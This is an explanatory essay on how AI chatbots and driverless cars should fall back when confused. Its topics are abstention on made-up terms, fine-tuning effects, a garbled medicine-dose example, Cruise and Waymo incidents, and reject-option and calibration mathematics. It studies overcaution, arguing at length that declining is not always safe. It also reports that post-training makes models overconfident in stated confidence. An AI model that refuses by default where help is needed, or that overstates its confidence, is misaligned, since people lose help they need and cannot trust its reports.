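Size no longer has the simple effect that Ivgi and colleagues found. In the programming test, baseless responses to theoretically impossible requests fell from 84% in the smallest models to 32% in the largest, but for plausible things that don't exist, they fell only from 88% to 61%. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) found that larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones in the same family. On questions about the meaning of made-up technical terms, the Qwen 3 models improved up to 14 billion parameters, where 8% of replies treated the term as real,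 but the 32-billion version did so in 14% of replies. In the Llama 3 family, the rate rose from 26% in the small model to 51% in the large one.

The form of the question also changed the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 3% of the made-up terms as real when Jung and Gonen asked whether the terms existed, but 35% when they asked what the terms meant. Asking what a term means assumes that it exists, and the model often continues from that assumption.

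Invented names may be an easy test of whether models abstain when they don't know. *HalluHard* (2026) compared questions about fictitious artworks and research papers with questions about real but obscure ones, and the models abstained more readily on the fictitious items. Jung and Gonen recommend testing with nonexistent concepts in place of rare ones, because abstention rates on the two rose and fell together across models and question types (a correlation of 0.76). Both findings can hold, since two rates can move together while one stays higher. If both do, results on made-up terms can show which models are more likely to invent details, but may understate how often they do so about a rare disease or a little-known law.

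### Control through unfamiliar fine-tuning examples

Models without post-training seem to express doubt according to the habits of their training text. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) compared small models trained on English, Japanese and Classical Chinese. The models assigned lower probabilities to text about unfamiliar topics, but none used words such as "perhaps" or "not sure" significantly more often when writing about them. The Classical Chinese model expressed doubt in 8.3% of its replies on familiar topics and 3.5% on unfamiliar ones.

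Post-training can change this. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied fine-tuning, in which developers continue training on a smaller set of example questions and answers. Some examples are familiar, in that the initial training already gave the model the knowledge it needs to answer them. For the unfamiliar examples, the model has nothing from which to work out the answer, but it can still reduce its loss by learning what sort of answer such questions usually get. The researchers call this a "blind guess":

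$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

The formula has the same form as the optimal constant solution, except that it sums only over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples $\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}$, with target answers $s_i$. The hypothesis is that the model defaults to this guess when it later receives an unfamiliar question.

To test it, the team fine-tuned copies of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, changing only the treatment of unfamiliar examples. The first experiment used multiple-choice questions with options A to D. One training set spread the correct answers evenly over the four letters. The other did the same for familiar examples but split the answers to unfamiliar ones evenly between B and C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached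 25% for each letter, and the second model's approached 50% for B and 50% for C.

The second experiment used short trivia questions. The researchers judged how familiar each question was to the model by sampling 12 answers before fine-tuning and counting the wrong ones. They then made three training sets.

| Target answers in fine-tuning | Behaviour as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
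| The correct answer for every example | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar examples, the correct answer for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" for an equal share of examples, regardless of familiarity | No increase in "I don't know" |

The third set rules out the simplest explanation, that any model will say "I don't know" when in doubt if it has seen the phrase often enough. The phrase has to be paired with the questions that this particular model can't answer. The first set contained no false statements, yet training on it produced a model that answered unfamiliar questions wrongly. Correct answers that a model has no way of deriving appear to teach it to produce what looks like an answer without the knowledge behind it. Rewards in reinforcement learning, another kind of post-training, shifted the default in a similar way. The model guessed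 when abstaining was penalized as much as an error and abstained when there was no penalty for it.

These experiments cover one fairly small model, which the team fine-tuned for specific tasks and tested on questions from the same collections as the training questions. Kang and colleagues point out that their account fits wholly unfamiliar questions, whereas many real questions are partly familiar. For example, someone may ask about a real but minor author whose name appeared in the model's training data but whose books did not. The obscure works in *HalluHard* are also partly familiar, and models invented more about them than about works that don't exist.

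The evidence that developers can shift the default is less direct for newer models. Arena, a platform that compares AI models, describes BullshitBench, a test of 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. Three models judge the replies, including at least two that were also tested. Across 88 model configurations in early 2026, the share of clear objections ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude Opus 4.1 objected to 43% of the questions, and the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 91%. Larger models tended to do better, but DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, objected to only 13%. In several model families, extra reasoning made the results worse. Arena concludes that developers can train models to object to nonsense, but the scores don't show whether unfamiliar fine-tuning examples or some other part of the training made the difference.

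### Predictable but unsafe

The optimal constant solution minimises average error on the training data, which is different from minimising harm. A clinic might train a program to sort patients' messages, of which 95% are routine and 5% are urgent. Given a garbled message about chest pain, a program that reverts fully to the optimal constant solution will assign a 95% probability to "routine", and the message will wait in the ordinary queue. If the developers instead set a penalty of 100 for missing an urgent message and 1 for a needless call back, choosing "routine" without using the message's content carries an average penalty of 5, while choosing "urgent" carries one of 0.95, so the program's default becomes a call to the patient. The data are the same in both cases, but in the second the developers identified the hazard and built it into the penalty.

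Even a well-chosen default supplies only the behaviour of a safe state. It lacks a trigger that the surrounding software can observe and a rule for returning to normal operation. A chatbot that has learned to write "I don't know" about unfamiliar matters may therefore be useful as a backup when a monitor misses a confusing message, but developers would still have to test how often it writes the phrase when it should.

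Anyone designing a safe state would also have to test it under many wordings. Dasu and colleagues presented their impossible requests in ten kinds of social setting. Models produced baseless code 64% of the time when the request was for a company's internal documentation, and 43% of the time when it came from someone learning the programming language. The requests in the two groups were not identical, but the settings ranked in the same order after the researchers allowed for the type of request. The setting has no bearing on whether a package exists, so a safe state that depended on the setting would protect the student better than the company.

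## Which responses could count as safe

The clinic's program has only a few possible outputs, so its developers can make "call the patient" the default. A chatbot can write anything, so its developers have to choose how it should respond when it can't make sense of a message. Seven candidates come up often: no output, a fixed message, "I don't know", a clarifying question, general information, handover to someone else, and ending the exchange. All seven avoid a wrong answer, but their effects on the person are very different.

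### A dose with the number missing

A father asks a general-purpose chatbot in a voice message, "My daughter's got a temperature. Can I give her [door slams] millilitres of paracetamol syrup?" Suppose the speech recogniser marks the number as unintelligible. If it inserted a plausible number instead, the fallback would not start. The main hazard is that the girl gets too much medicine. A lesser one is that she gets none and has an uncomfortable night.

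| Response | Hazard it removes | Hazard it creates |
|---|---|---|
| **No output** | A wrong answer from the model | The father can't tell whether the message arrived, and may guess |
| **Fixed message** ("Sorry, something went wrong") | A wrong answer, even if the model itself is faulty | He doesn't learn which part failed, so he may give up |
| **"I don't know"** | A wrong answer | He may think that nobody knows the dose, although it is on the carton |
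| **Clarifying question** | A wrong guess about the amount | Delay, and a second message that may also be garbled |
| **General information without the number** | A verdict on an amount he didn't mention | He may take it as approval of the amount he had in mind |
| **Handover** to a pharmacist, a helpline or another program | Dependence on the confused model | Waiting, or nobody at the other end |
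| **Ending the exchange** | Further errors in the same conversation | He can't correct the misunderstanding |

"I don't know" is also inaccurate here. The model may have learned the dosing instructions, and it lacks only one word of the question. Saying that the amount was inaudible gives a father a reason to repeat it, which "I don't know" does not.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, contains a very similar case. A user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI approves a reply in which the model says the label is hard to read and asks for the medicine's name. It rejects both a guess that the pill is ibuprofen and a bare "I can't answer that."

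The clarifying question suits the father because he has the missing fact and can supply it in seconds. A good version repeats what the model heard and asks for everything the answer depends on: "I heard paracetamol syrup, but not the amount. How many millilitres, how old is she, and what strength is on the bottle?" Even a perfect recording would have lacked her age and the strength of the syrup. When he replies, the model should repeat the amount so he can catch a second error.

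OpenAI says its models should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking a question. Usually they should attempt an answer and state the assumption. If asked about popular colleges in Rochester, a model should list those in Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant another Rochester. OpenAI considers it a mistake to ask "New York or Minnesota?" first. With the father's message, a model should ask first because a wrong assumption could hurt a child. How serious the consequences must be before declining is better than answering is a separate question.

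Clarifying questions also need someone who can answer them. OpenAI encourages them only in interactive settings, and says the model should go ahead despite some ambiguity when another program will read the output. If a hospital used the same model to turn dictated notes into database entries, a question about an unclear dose would end up in the dose field. The database's designers would have to provide another option, such as a permitted value of "inaudible". In a similar example from OpenAI, a developer provides a special function that the model can call to ask a question.

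Developers and users can override this guidance with their own instructions, because OpenAI labels it a "guideline", the lowest of the five levels of authority listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The wording quoted here dates from October 2025. OpenAI has since revised the document, and in August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

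The specification also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking supports keeping an invented number out of the reply, but "no answer" covers most of the table above, from silence to a well-chosen question. Whether the father gets silence or a well-chosen question matters more to him than whether a right answer is hedged or confident.

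On a quiet evening, the best response is probably the question, together with a reminder that the carton gives doses by age. A pharmacist is a sensible second choice if the father can't find the carton. The software then has to tell the pharmacist that a number is missing, because a summary such as "father asks about paracetamol dose" would leave that out.

### The same gap in an emergency

In a variation on the message, the father says, "My daughter's drunk", the door slams over the amount, and the message ends with "millilitres of paracetamol syrup". The main hazard is now delay. The amount will matter to a doctor or a poisons centre, but the father should call one of them whether she drank 20 millilitres or 100. The early signs of a paracetamol overdose can be so slight that he wrongly thinks she is fine.

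Handover therefore comes before the clarifying question. If the model first asks how much she drank, he may go looking for the bottle to measure what is left instead of making the call. The model can ask afterwards, or leave the question to the person who takes the call.

The fixed message "If someone may have taken too much medicine, call the emergency number now" would cause needless alarm as a reply to the first message, but it is close to ideal as a reply to the second. Doctors can check its wording months in advance. A reply the model writes on the spot might be kinder and more specific, but it might also contain an error.

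Silence may even be safer than a clarifying question. If the app has obviously stopped working, the father turns to his phone within seconds, while a series of polite questions can keep him at the screen for minutes. A message such as "One moment, I'm checking" can delay him in the same way.

When a confusing message may involve an overdose, general facts about normal doses are a distraction, but a sentence on what to do after an overdose is one of the most useful things the model can write.

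Ending the exchange becomes dangerous as well as unhelpful, because the father may get no answer on the line and come back. Under OpenAI's rules for conversations about mental health, the model should "never change or quit the conversation". OpenAI also rejects a reply that tells a suicidal user the model isn't a therapist, encourages the user to find one and names a hotline to use in the meantime. The approved reply acknowledges what the person has written, then gives the emergency and hotline numbers. A referral alone is therefore not enough by OpenAI's standard, and the conversation should stay open in case the call fails.

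*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models, sets a minimum for such cases. Claude should by default refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information whenever there is a risk to human life, and a business that builds a product on Claude can't switch this off. If the father had sent his message to a supermarket's recipe assistant built on Claude, the assistant should still have told him to call for help.

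### The argument that declining is always safe

The emergency is awkward for a common view, which is that a model in doubt can always decline and at least do no harm. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A response can do harm only by adding something to the world, such as a false statement or an action.
2. A system that declines adds nothing.
3. So declining does no harm.
4. A response that does no harm is safe.
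5. So declining is always safe.

Refusing is always safe in a narrow sense, and Anthropic relies on this. Claude has seven "hard constraints", absolute prohibitions such as never giving serious help to people who want weapons capable of mass casualties. They restrict what Claude itself does and never require it to bring anything about, so Claude can obey all of them by doing nothing, however confusing the situation. Askell and colleagues write that this "null action of refusal" is always compatible with the hard constraints.

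That result depends on the list containing only prohibitions. The same document also includes a duty to refer people to emergency services when a life is at risk, and silence can violate that duty. Askell and colleagues therefore warn that refusal may conflict with Claude's other values and that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'". They include direct harms, such as people not getting information they needed, and indirect ones, such as weakening the case that an AI system can be both safe and helpful.

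The general argument goes wrong in premise 1, which leaves out what the system did before the reply. People act differently when they rely on a system, so a refusal can harm them. Suppose a health insurer replaces its night-time nurse line with a chatbot. If the chatbot declines the father's question, he is worse off than if nobody had built it. Similarly, a lifeguard who sits still doesn't make the sea more dangerous, but people swim out further because she is on duty.

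Premise 2 is false in smaller ways. A refusal takes time to arrive and carries information, some of it misleading. The father may infer that his question was improper, or that the amount he mentioned can't be very dangerous because the chatbot didn't warn him. If a model can also take actions, stopping may leave a task half done, with the old booking cancelled and the new one not yet made.

If a person has never had a doctor, a pharmacist or a leaflet within reach, a refusal leaves them exactly where they were, so premise 1 may hold. Premise 4 fails because the argument treats a response as safe if it causes no harm, whereas engineers call a state safe if the remaining risk is tolerable, whatever its cause. For example, a closed valve on a reactor's cooling line adds nothing to the reactor, but it isn't a safe state because the reactor overheats without coolant.

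The same point follows from Fowler's measure of how much good a safety function would do if it always worked. Declining greatly reduces the risk of a wrong answer from the model, but by itself it does not reduce the risk that the father guesses how much to pour.

A defender can reply that causing harm is morally worse than failing to prevent it, and that the maker of a free chatbot doesn't owe everybody an answer. This argument has some force. Askell and colleagues say Claude should weigh, among other factors, whether it would be the proximate cause of a harm. But while that is a reason to blame a developer less for a refusal than for a wrong dose, it doesn't lower the risk to the child.

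The argument still supports a narrower claim, that declining is safe if the hazard lies in the answer itself, the person learns at once that no answer is coming, and a better source is within reach. The father with a carton in the kitchen cupboard is in that position, and a plain refusal would do him little harm, but the insurer's customer at two in the morning may not be.

### Cruise and the wrong diagnosis

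If a fallback involves doing something, such as handing over or giving emergency advice, there is also a risk that the system will choose it in the wrong situation. A driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, did this in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. The taxi was crossing a junction beside a human-driven Nissan when the Nissan struck a pedestrian, who ended up in the taxi's lane.

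*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next nine seconds from the reports of an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The taxi hit the woman at just under 19 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with her underneath. Its collision-detection software had classified the event as a side impact, so the car tried to reach a minimal risk condition out of traffic. A twentieth of a second after stopping, it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

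The investigators found no hardware or software failure, although an error in the car's mapping contributed to the decision to move. Koopman treats the crash as a case of functional insufficiency, the kind of hazard ISO 21448 addresses. The trigger worked and the transition began promptly. The intended end state, a car parked out of traffic, suited the accident the software had recorded but not the one that had happened.

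A cruder mechanism ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the motion, a front wheel spun, and the wheel slip put the car into a degraded mode that slowed it to a halt. Otherwise the car might have kept dragging her for up to 100 feet. The software never identified a person under the car, although a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The wheel-slip trigger didn't depend on identifying her, since it responded only to the car not moving as it should.

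When a system can't tell which of two situations it is in, its designers can compare how each response turns out in both.

| | Minor side impact | Person under the car |
|---|---|---|
| **Pull over** | Clears the lane | Drags the person |
| **Stay still and wait for a human decision** | Blocks the lane for a while | Leaves the person where rescuers can reach her |

Staying still has a much better worst case. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving by then. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, argues that waiting for their confirmation could have prevented the dragging. Cruise later recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, closed its investigation with *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), which quotes Cruise as saying that a car with the new version would have remained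 stationary that night.

A chatbot can misinterpret missing words, just as the taxi misinterpreted the collision. Suppose the slamming door had drowned out the father's verb as well as the number, leaving only "My daughter" and "millilitres of paracetamol syrup". If the model treats this as a question about a future dose, its reply will be a question about how much he wants to give. That is the best reply if she has not had any syrup, but a poor one if she has already drunk it. The equivalent of the taxi staying still is a reply that works in both cases: "I missed part of that. If she has already taken it and it may be too much, call the emergency number now. If not, wait before giving her any, and tell me how many millilitres you meant."

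Askell and colleagues suggest an exercise that helps with such wording, in which Claude imagines 1,000 users sending the same message. So many people write to Claude that its way of responding is more like a policy than a single choice. Askell and colleagues are mainly concerned with users' differing intentions, but the exercise also works for differing meanings. If 990 of the 1,000 parents are asking before the dose and 10 after it, the extra sentence takes 990 people a few seconds to read and may get 10 children to treatment sooner. A garbled pizza order doesn't need the same sentence. If every unclear message got a warning, people would soon learn to skip them, and Askell and colleagues count excessive warnings among Claude's possible faults.

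### Waymo and the crowded fallback

Staying still and asking a human worked badly in the same city two years later. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes also ask for confirmation before proceeding.

Waymo's account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. But a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog, and in some cases the delayed replies added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed. Waymo blames the outage for most of the gridlock. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

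In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith describes taxis that appeared to have stopped in junctions and live traffic lanes, some blocking others. Clearing such a jam may mean freeing particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent. Smith also suspects that companies manage requests for remote help badly. If they sort and assign requests poorly, delays can grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. He adds that if the power cut had also brought down all wireless communications, the cars would have received no remote help.

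A single taxi does little harm by pausing at a dark junction until someone confirms that it may go. The trouble came when many taxis did so at once for the same reason. This resembles what safety engineers call a *common-cause failure*, in which one event disables several parts that were supposed to fail independently. Here no part had failed, but one event sent many cars into the same fallback. The Cruise case involved the opposite hazard. Koopman thinks intense criticism of earlier robotaxis that had blocked traffic may have encouraged designers to make cars pull over quickly. Designers who correct for one of these hazards can easily increase the other.

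Chatbots are more exposed to this than taxis, because millions of people may use copies of one model behind one speech recogniser. Suppose the father's app passes garbled medical questions to a nurse line that can take 20 calls an hour and normally gets five from the app. A faulty update then makes the recogniser garble numbers for everybody, so the app sends 60 callers an hour and the queue grows by 40 an hour. After three hours, 120 people are waiting, and anyone who calls then will wait six hours, including people who have never used the app. Given the information the model had, each handover was the right choice for that person.

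In response to the blackout, Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Its longer-term remedy is to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. The app's developers could likewise count handovers across all conversations, since a single conversation contains no sign that the line is full. They could put urgent callers first and, when the line is full, switch to a fixed message that refers people to the carton and the emergency number. A developer who chooses handover as a safe state therefore has to specify how many people it can take at once and what happens to anyone beyond that limit.

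### Attainable and expected minimal risk

People disagree about taxis that wait in a live lane because SAE J3016 lets the form of the minimal risk condition vary with the type and extent of the system's own failure. In an essay for the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, Smith proposes splitting "minimal risk condition" into two terms.

The *attainable* minimal risk condition is the state that a vehicle can reach given the limits of its automated driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The *expected* minimal risk condition is the state that it should reach given the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings, but not those of the driving system. In a simplified notation, let $S(a, v, e)$ be the set of states that are within reach for a driving system $a$ in a vehicle $v$ and an environment $e$, and let $R(s)$ be the risk in state $s$.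 Then

$$s_{\text{attainable}} = \arg\min_{s \in S(a,\,v,\,e)} R(s) \qquad\qquad s_{\text{expected}} = \arg\min_{s \in S(a^*,\,v,\,e)} R(s)$$

where $a^*$ is a driving system that works as it should. Smith's three examples show when the two come apart.

| Event | Attainable | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
| A blizzard makes a narrow road impassable | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
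| A collision with a deer destroys critical sensors | Stop in the lane | Stop on the shoulder |

After the broken driveshaft, no driving system could do better than stop in the lane. After the collision with the deer, the car can still roll and the shoulder is free, but the system can no longer detect whether the way there is clear. Stopping in the lane may then be the best it can do, and it should do so, but Smith still considers the system to have failed.

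He wants the standard to require the vehicle to stop outside live traffic lanes unless something other than the driving system prevents it. Without this minimum requirement, he argues, part of the standard becomes circular. At level 3 of automation in SAE J3016, a human must be ready to take over, while at level 4 the system is supposed to reach the minimal risk condition without help. If that condition is whatever the system can achieve at the time, every system that manages to stop achieves it and counts as level 4, which leaves no systems at level 3.

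Language models have the same problem, and it is worse because they nearly always produce something, even if it is an invented fact or a loop. If the safe state is whatever a confused model does, every model has one, and the term no longer distinguishes a designed fallback from an accident. The expected state has to be based on the person's situation and on what a competent system could do with the same message.

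For the garbled dose, a reasonable minimum would be for the model not to invent an amount, to tell the father that the amount was missing, to give him a way to continue and, if a life may be at risk, to tell him whom to call. Anthropic sets two of these as defaults for Claude, whatever a business instructs. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and refer them to emergency services when a life may be at risk. Askell and colleagues wrote these defaults for products that restrict what Claude may discuss, but they don't depend on why the model can't answer.

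Stanford CIS also published Smith's main doubt about his own proposal, which is that the driving system is hard to separate from the rest of the vehicle. A brake actuator could belong to either. In chatbots, the speech recogniser is similarly hard to classify. In ChatGPT's standard voice mode, a separate program transcribes the speech, so a lost number is like the broken driveshaft, and the model can't be expected to recover it. In the advanced mode, the model processes the sound itself, so the same slamming door causes a problem inside the model.

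The choice of boundary matters most when the transcript looks fine. If the recogniser writes "fifty" for "fifteen" with low confidence and the software discards the confidence figure, a model that answers about fifty has done all that anyone could expect of it. The product as a whole has still fallen short, because it had the low confidence figure and could have asked for confirmation. Since the father is using the whole product, the wider boundary is better for judging whether he is safe.

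Smith doesn't lower the minimum standard for a badly designed car. A driving system without adequate backup power falls short of it if the main supply fails. A small, cheap model that can't reliably ask a sensible question would likewise be held to the same standard as a large one, and its developers might have to meet it by having the software around the model send a fixed message.

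## When declining is better than answering

A chatbot often has an answer that is only probably right. Whether it should give that answer depends on the chance of error and on how the harm from a wrong answer compares with the harm from no answer. The classic rule for this choice comes from Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition, the sorting of inputs such as printed characters into classes.

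### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs $L$, declining costs $d$ and a right answer costs nothing. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being wrong, giving it costs $pL$ on average. Declining is better when

$$pL > d, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{d}{L}$$

Suppose a wrong answer causes a loss of $L = 100$. If declining causes a loss of $d = 10$, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. The father with the paracetamol carton in his cupboard is closer to this case. If declining is itself dangerous and $d = 60$, the model should answer whenever it is more than 40% confident. An example might be a hiker without phone signal who asks a model stored on the phone how to warm a friend with hypothermia. An answer with an even chance of being right then causes an average loss of 50, which is less than the 60 from declining.

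Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state Chow's rule for two classes with a confidence threshold of at least 50%, because the more likely class always has a probability of at least 50%. With $d$ at 60, the threshold is 40%, so a model should never decline a yes-or-no question. An open question can have dozens of candidate answers, so even the best may fall below 40%.

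Some errors are also worse than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a general version of the rule, in which the program finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and declines if that loss exceeds $d$, the loss from declining. Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 95%. A wrong "yes" has a loss of 100, while a wrong "no" has a loss of 5 because the person skips a harmless dose. The expected loss is then 5 for "yes" and 4.75 for "no". If declining has a loss of 4, the model should decline even though it is 95% sure the medicines are safe together.

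The value of $d$ depends on how the model declines. If a clarifying question carries a penalty of 2 and a bare refusal carries a penalty of 10, the model should ask whenever the chance of error exceeds 2%. A better fallback therefore raises the confidence required for an answer. The penalty can also change during the day. As the queue for a nurse line grows, the penalty for handing someone over rises, and the model should answer more questions itself.

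### Coverage and selective risk

Chow's rule requires the cost of an error and the cost of declining to be on one scale, which Franc and colleagues consider difficult when the two have different physical units. A medical chatbot's developers, for example, may have to compare injuries with minutes of a nurse's time. They can avoid the comparison by setting a minimum coverage or a maximum selective risk.

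Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 600 and gets 30 of them wrong, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{600}{1000} = 60\% \qquad\qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{30}{600} = 5\%$$

Selective risk doesn't count the 400 questions the system declined. To see how the two quantities trade off, suppose the developers rank all 1,000 questions by the system's confidence and let it answer 200 more at a time, starting with those it is most confident about.

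| Coverage | Wrong answers in total | Selective risk | Error rate among the 200 just added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 1% | 1% |
| 40% | 10 | 2.5% | 4% |
| 60% | 30 | 5% | 10% |
| 80% | 72 | 9% | 21% |
| 100% | 150 | 15% | 39% |

On a graph of selective risk against coverage, these points form a curve that starts near zero and gets steeper. If the confidence scores were random, the curve would be a flat line at about 15%. If they separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, it would stay at zero up to 85% coverage and then climb to 15%.

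A developer can cap selective risk and have the system answer as many questions as possible, or fix coverage and minimize selective risk. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same strategy as Chow's rule, which is to answer when the expected loss from an error is below a threshold. The strategies differ only in where they set the threshold and how they handle cases exactly at it, which the system may have to settle at random.

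A cap on selective risk limits only the average error rate across the questions answered. In the table, a cap of 5% allows 600 answers, but the last 200 of these are wrong 10% of the time. The easy questions lower the average without helping the people who asked the hard ones. With $L$ at 100 and $d$ at 10, Chow's rule would also allow about 600 answers, because the break-even point is a 10% chance of error. With $d$ at 60, it would allow all 1,000.

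Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tested pairs of recent models on graduate-level science questions. One model chooses an answer and supports it with three to five claims. A second model, the checker, challenges the claims and then accepts or rejects the answer. The system reports an answer only if the checker accepts it and the first model never revised it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering and Claude Haiku 4.5 checking, the system reported answers to 77% of the questions, and 84.2% of those were right. With GPT-5.4 answering and GPT-5.4-mini checking, it reported answers to only 43%, but 97.6% of those were right.

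Whether the Claude pair's verdicts are useful depends on the loss from a wrong answer, $L$, and the loss from declining, $d$. The reported answers were wrong 15.8% of the time, and the held-back answers were wrong roughly 46% of the time. If $L$ is 100 and $d$ is 10, even the reported answers have an average loss of 15.8, so it would be better to decline every question. If $d$ is 60 instead, the system should give the held-back answers too. With $L$ at 100, the checker's verdict affects the best decision only if $d$ is between about 16 and 46.

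### Calibration

Chow's rule compares $p$ with $d/L$, so it needs a correct $p$. A model is *calibrated* if, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it, its reported confidence matches the actual probability that the answer is correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = q) = q$$

When a calibrated model gives answers with 90% confidence, 90% of them are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between wrong answers and declined ones when the probabilities contain errors. Suppose a model reports 92% confidence in a group of answers, but only 75% of them are right. If the loss from a wrong answer, $L$, is 100 and the loss from declining, $d$, is 10, the expected loss per answer is 8, so the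 model answers under Chow's rule. The actual average loss is 25, two and a half times the loss from declining.

Chatbots are often overconfident. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), language models generally have well-calibrated token probabilities after their initial training, but post-training significantly worsens their calibration. One reason is that the reward models used to score replies in post-training often favour confident ones, whether or not they are correct. Instead of using token probabilities, developers can ask the model to state its confidence. This stated confidence tends to be better calibrated, but it is also prone to overconfidence.

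ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, collected such statements from 15 leading models and graded them with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and one given with 50% scores 0.25, so lower is better. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than the benchmark's "calibrated-random" baseline. The problem may lie partly in how models express confidence, since *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy inside models that their stated confidence did not reflect.

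A calibrated model can still be bad at choosing which questions to answer. If it is right 85% of the time and reports 85% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are doubtful. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a small model they had fine-tuned to predict which mathematics problems it could solve. It predicted success on 82.4% of the problems, close to the 81.8% it actually solved, but only 79.0% of its individual predictions were right, fewer than if it had predicted success every time.

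A model's confidence figures can be wrong but still rank its answers well. Whether the model answers or declines depends only on which side of the threshold its confidence falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a cost ratio of 0.2, for which 88% and 96% confidence lead to the same decision because both exceed 80%. If the ranking is good, developers can find a suitable threshold by testing.

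### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, give a procedure that works with any uncertainty score, calibrated or not:

1. The developers collect questions with known answers, called the calibration set, and fix the model and its settings.
2. They choose a maximum error rate $\alpha$, a small probability $\delta$ that the guarantee may fail, and a list of $K$ candidate thresholds. They do this before seeing the results.
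3. The model answers every question. Software gives each answer an uncertainty score and marks it right or wrong.
4. For each threshold, the developers count the $n$ answers whose uncertainty is low enough to pass, and the errors among them.
5. They calculate an upper confidence bound, which is a figure that the true error rate is unlikely to exceed.
6. They select the threshold that accepts the most answers while its bound is no higher than $\alpha$. If no threshold qualifies, the procedure reports that the target is unattainable.

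The bound is necessary because a low error rate in the calibration set may be luck. The simpler of the two versions, based on Hoeffding's inequality, adds a margin that shrinks as $n$ grows:

$$B = \frac{\text{errors}}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The Clopper–Pearson version uses the exact binomial distribution and is often tighter. In both versions, the developers divide $\delta$ by $K$ because every extra threshold is another chance for a bound to fail. With five thresholds and a $\delta$ of 5%, each bound is allowed a 1% chance of failing, so the probability that any of them fails is at most 5%. If the calibration set is the 1,000 questions from the earlier table, the bounds are as follows.

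| Answers accepted | Observed error rate | Hoeffding bound | Clopper–Pearson bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 11.7% | 4.1% |
| 400 | 2.5% | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| 600 | 5% | 11.2% | 7.5% |
| 800 | 9% | 14.4% | 11.6% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 19.8% | 17.8% |

For a target of 8%, the Clopper–Pearson version selects the threshold that accepts 600 answers, while the Hoeffding version finds no threshold that meets the target. With the Clopper–Pearson threshold, the developers can be 95% confident that at most 8% of accepted answers will be wrong in the long run, but they can't promise the 5% error rate they observed.

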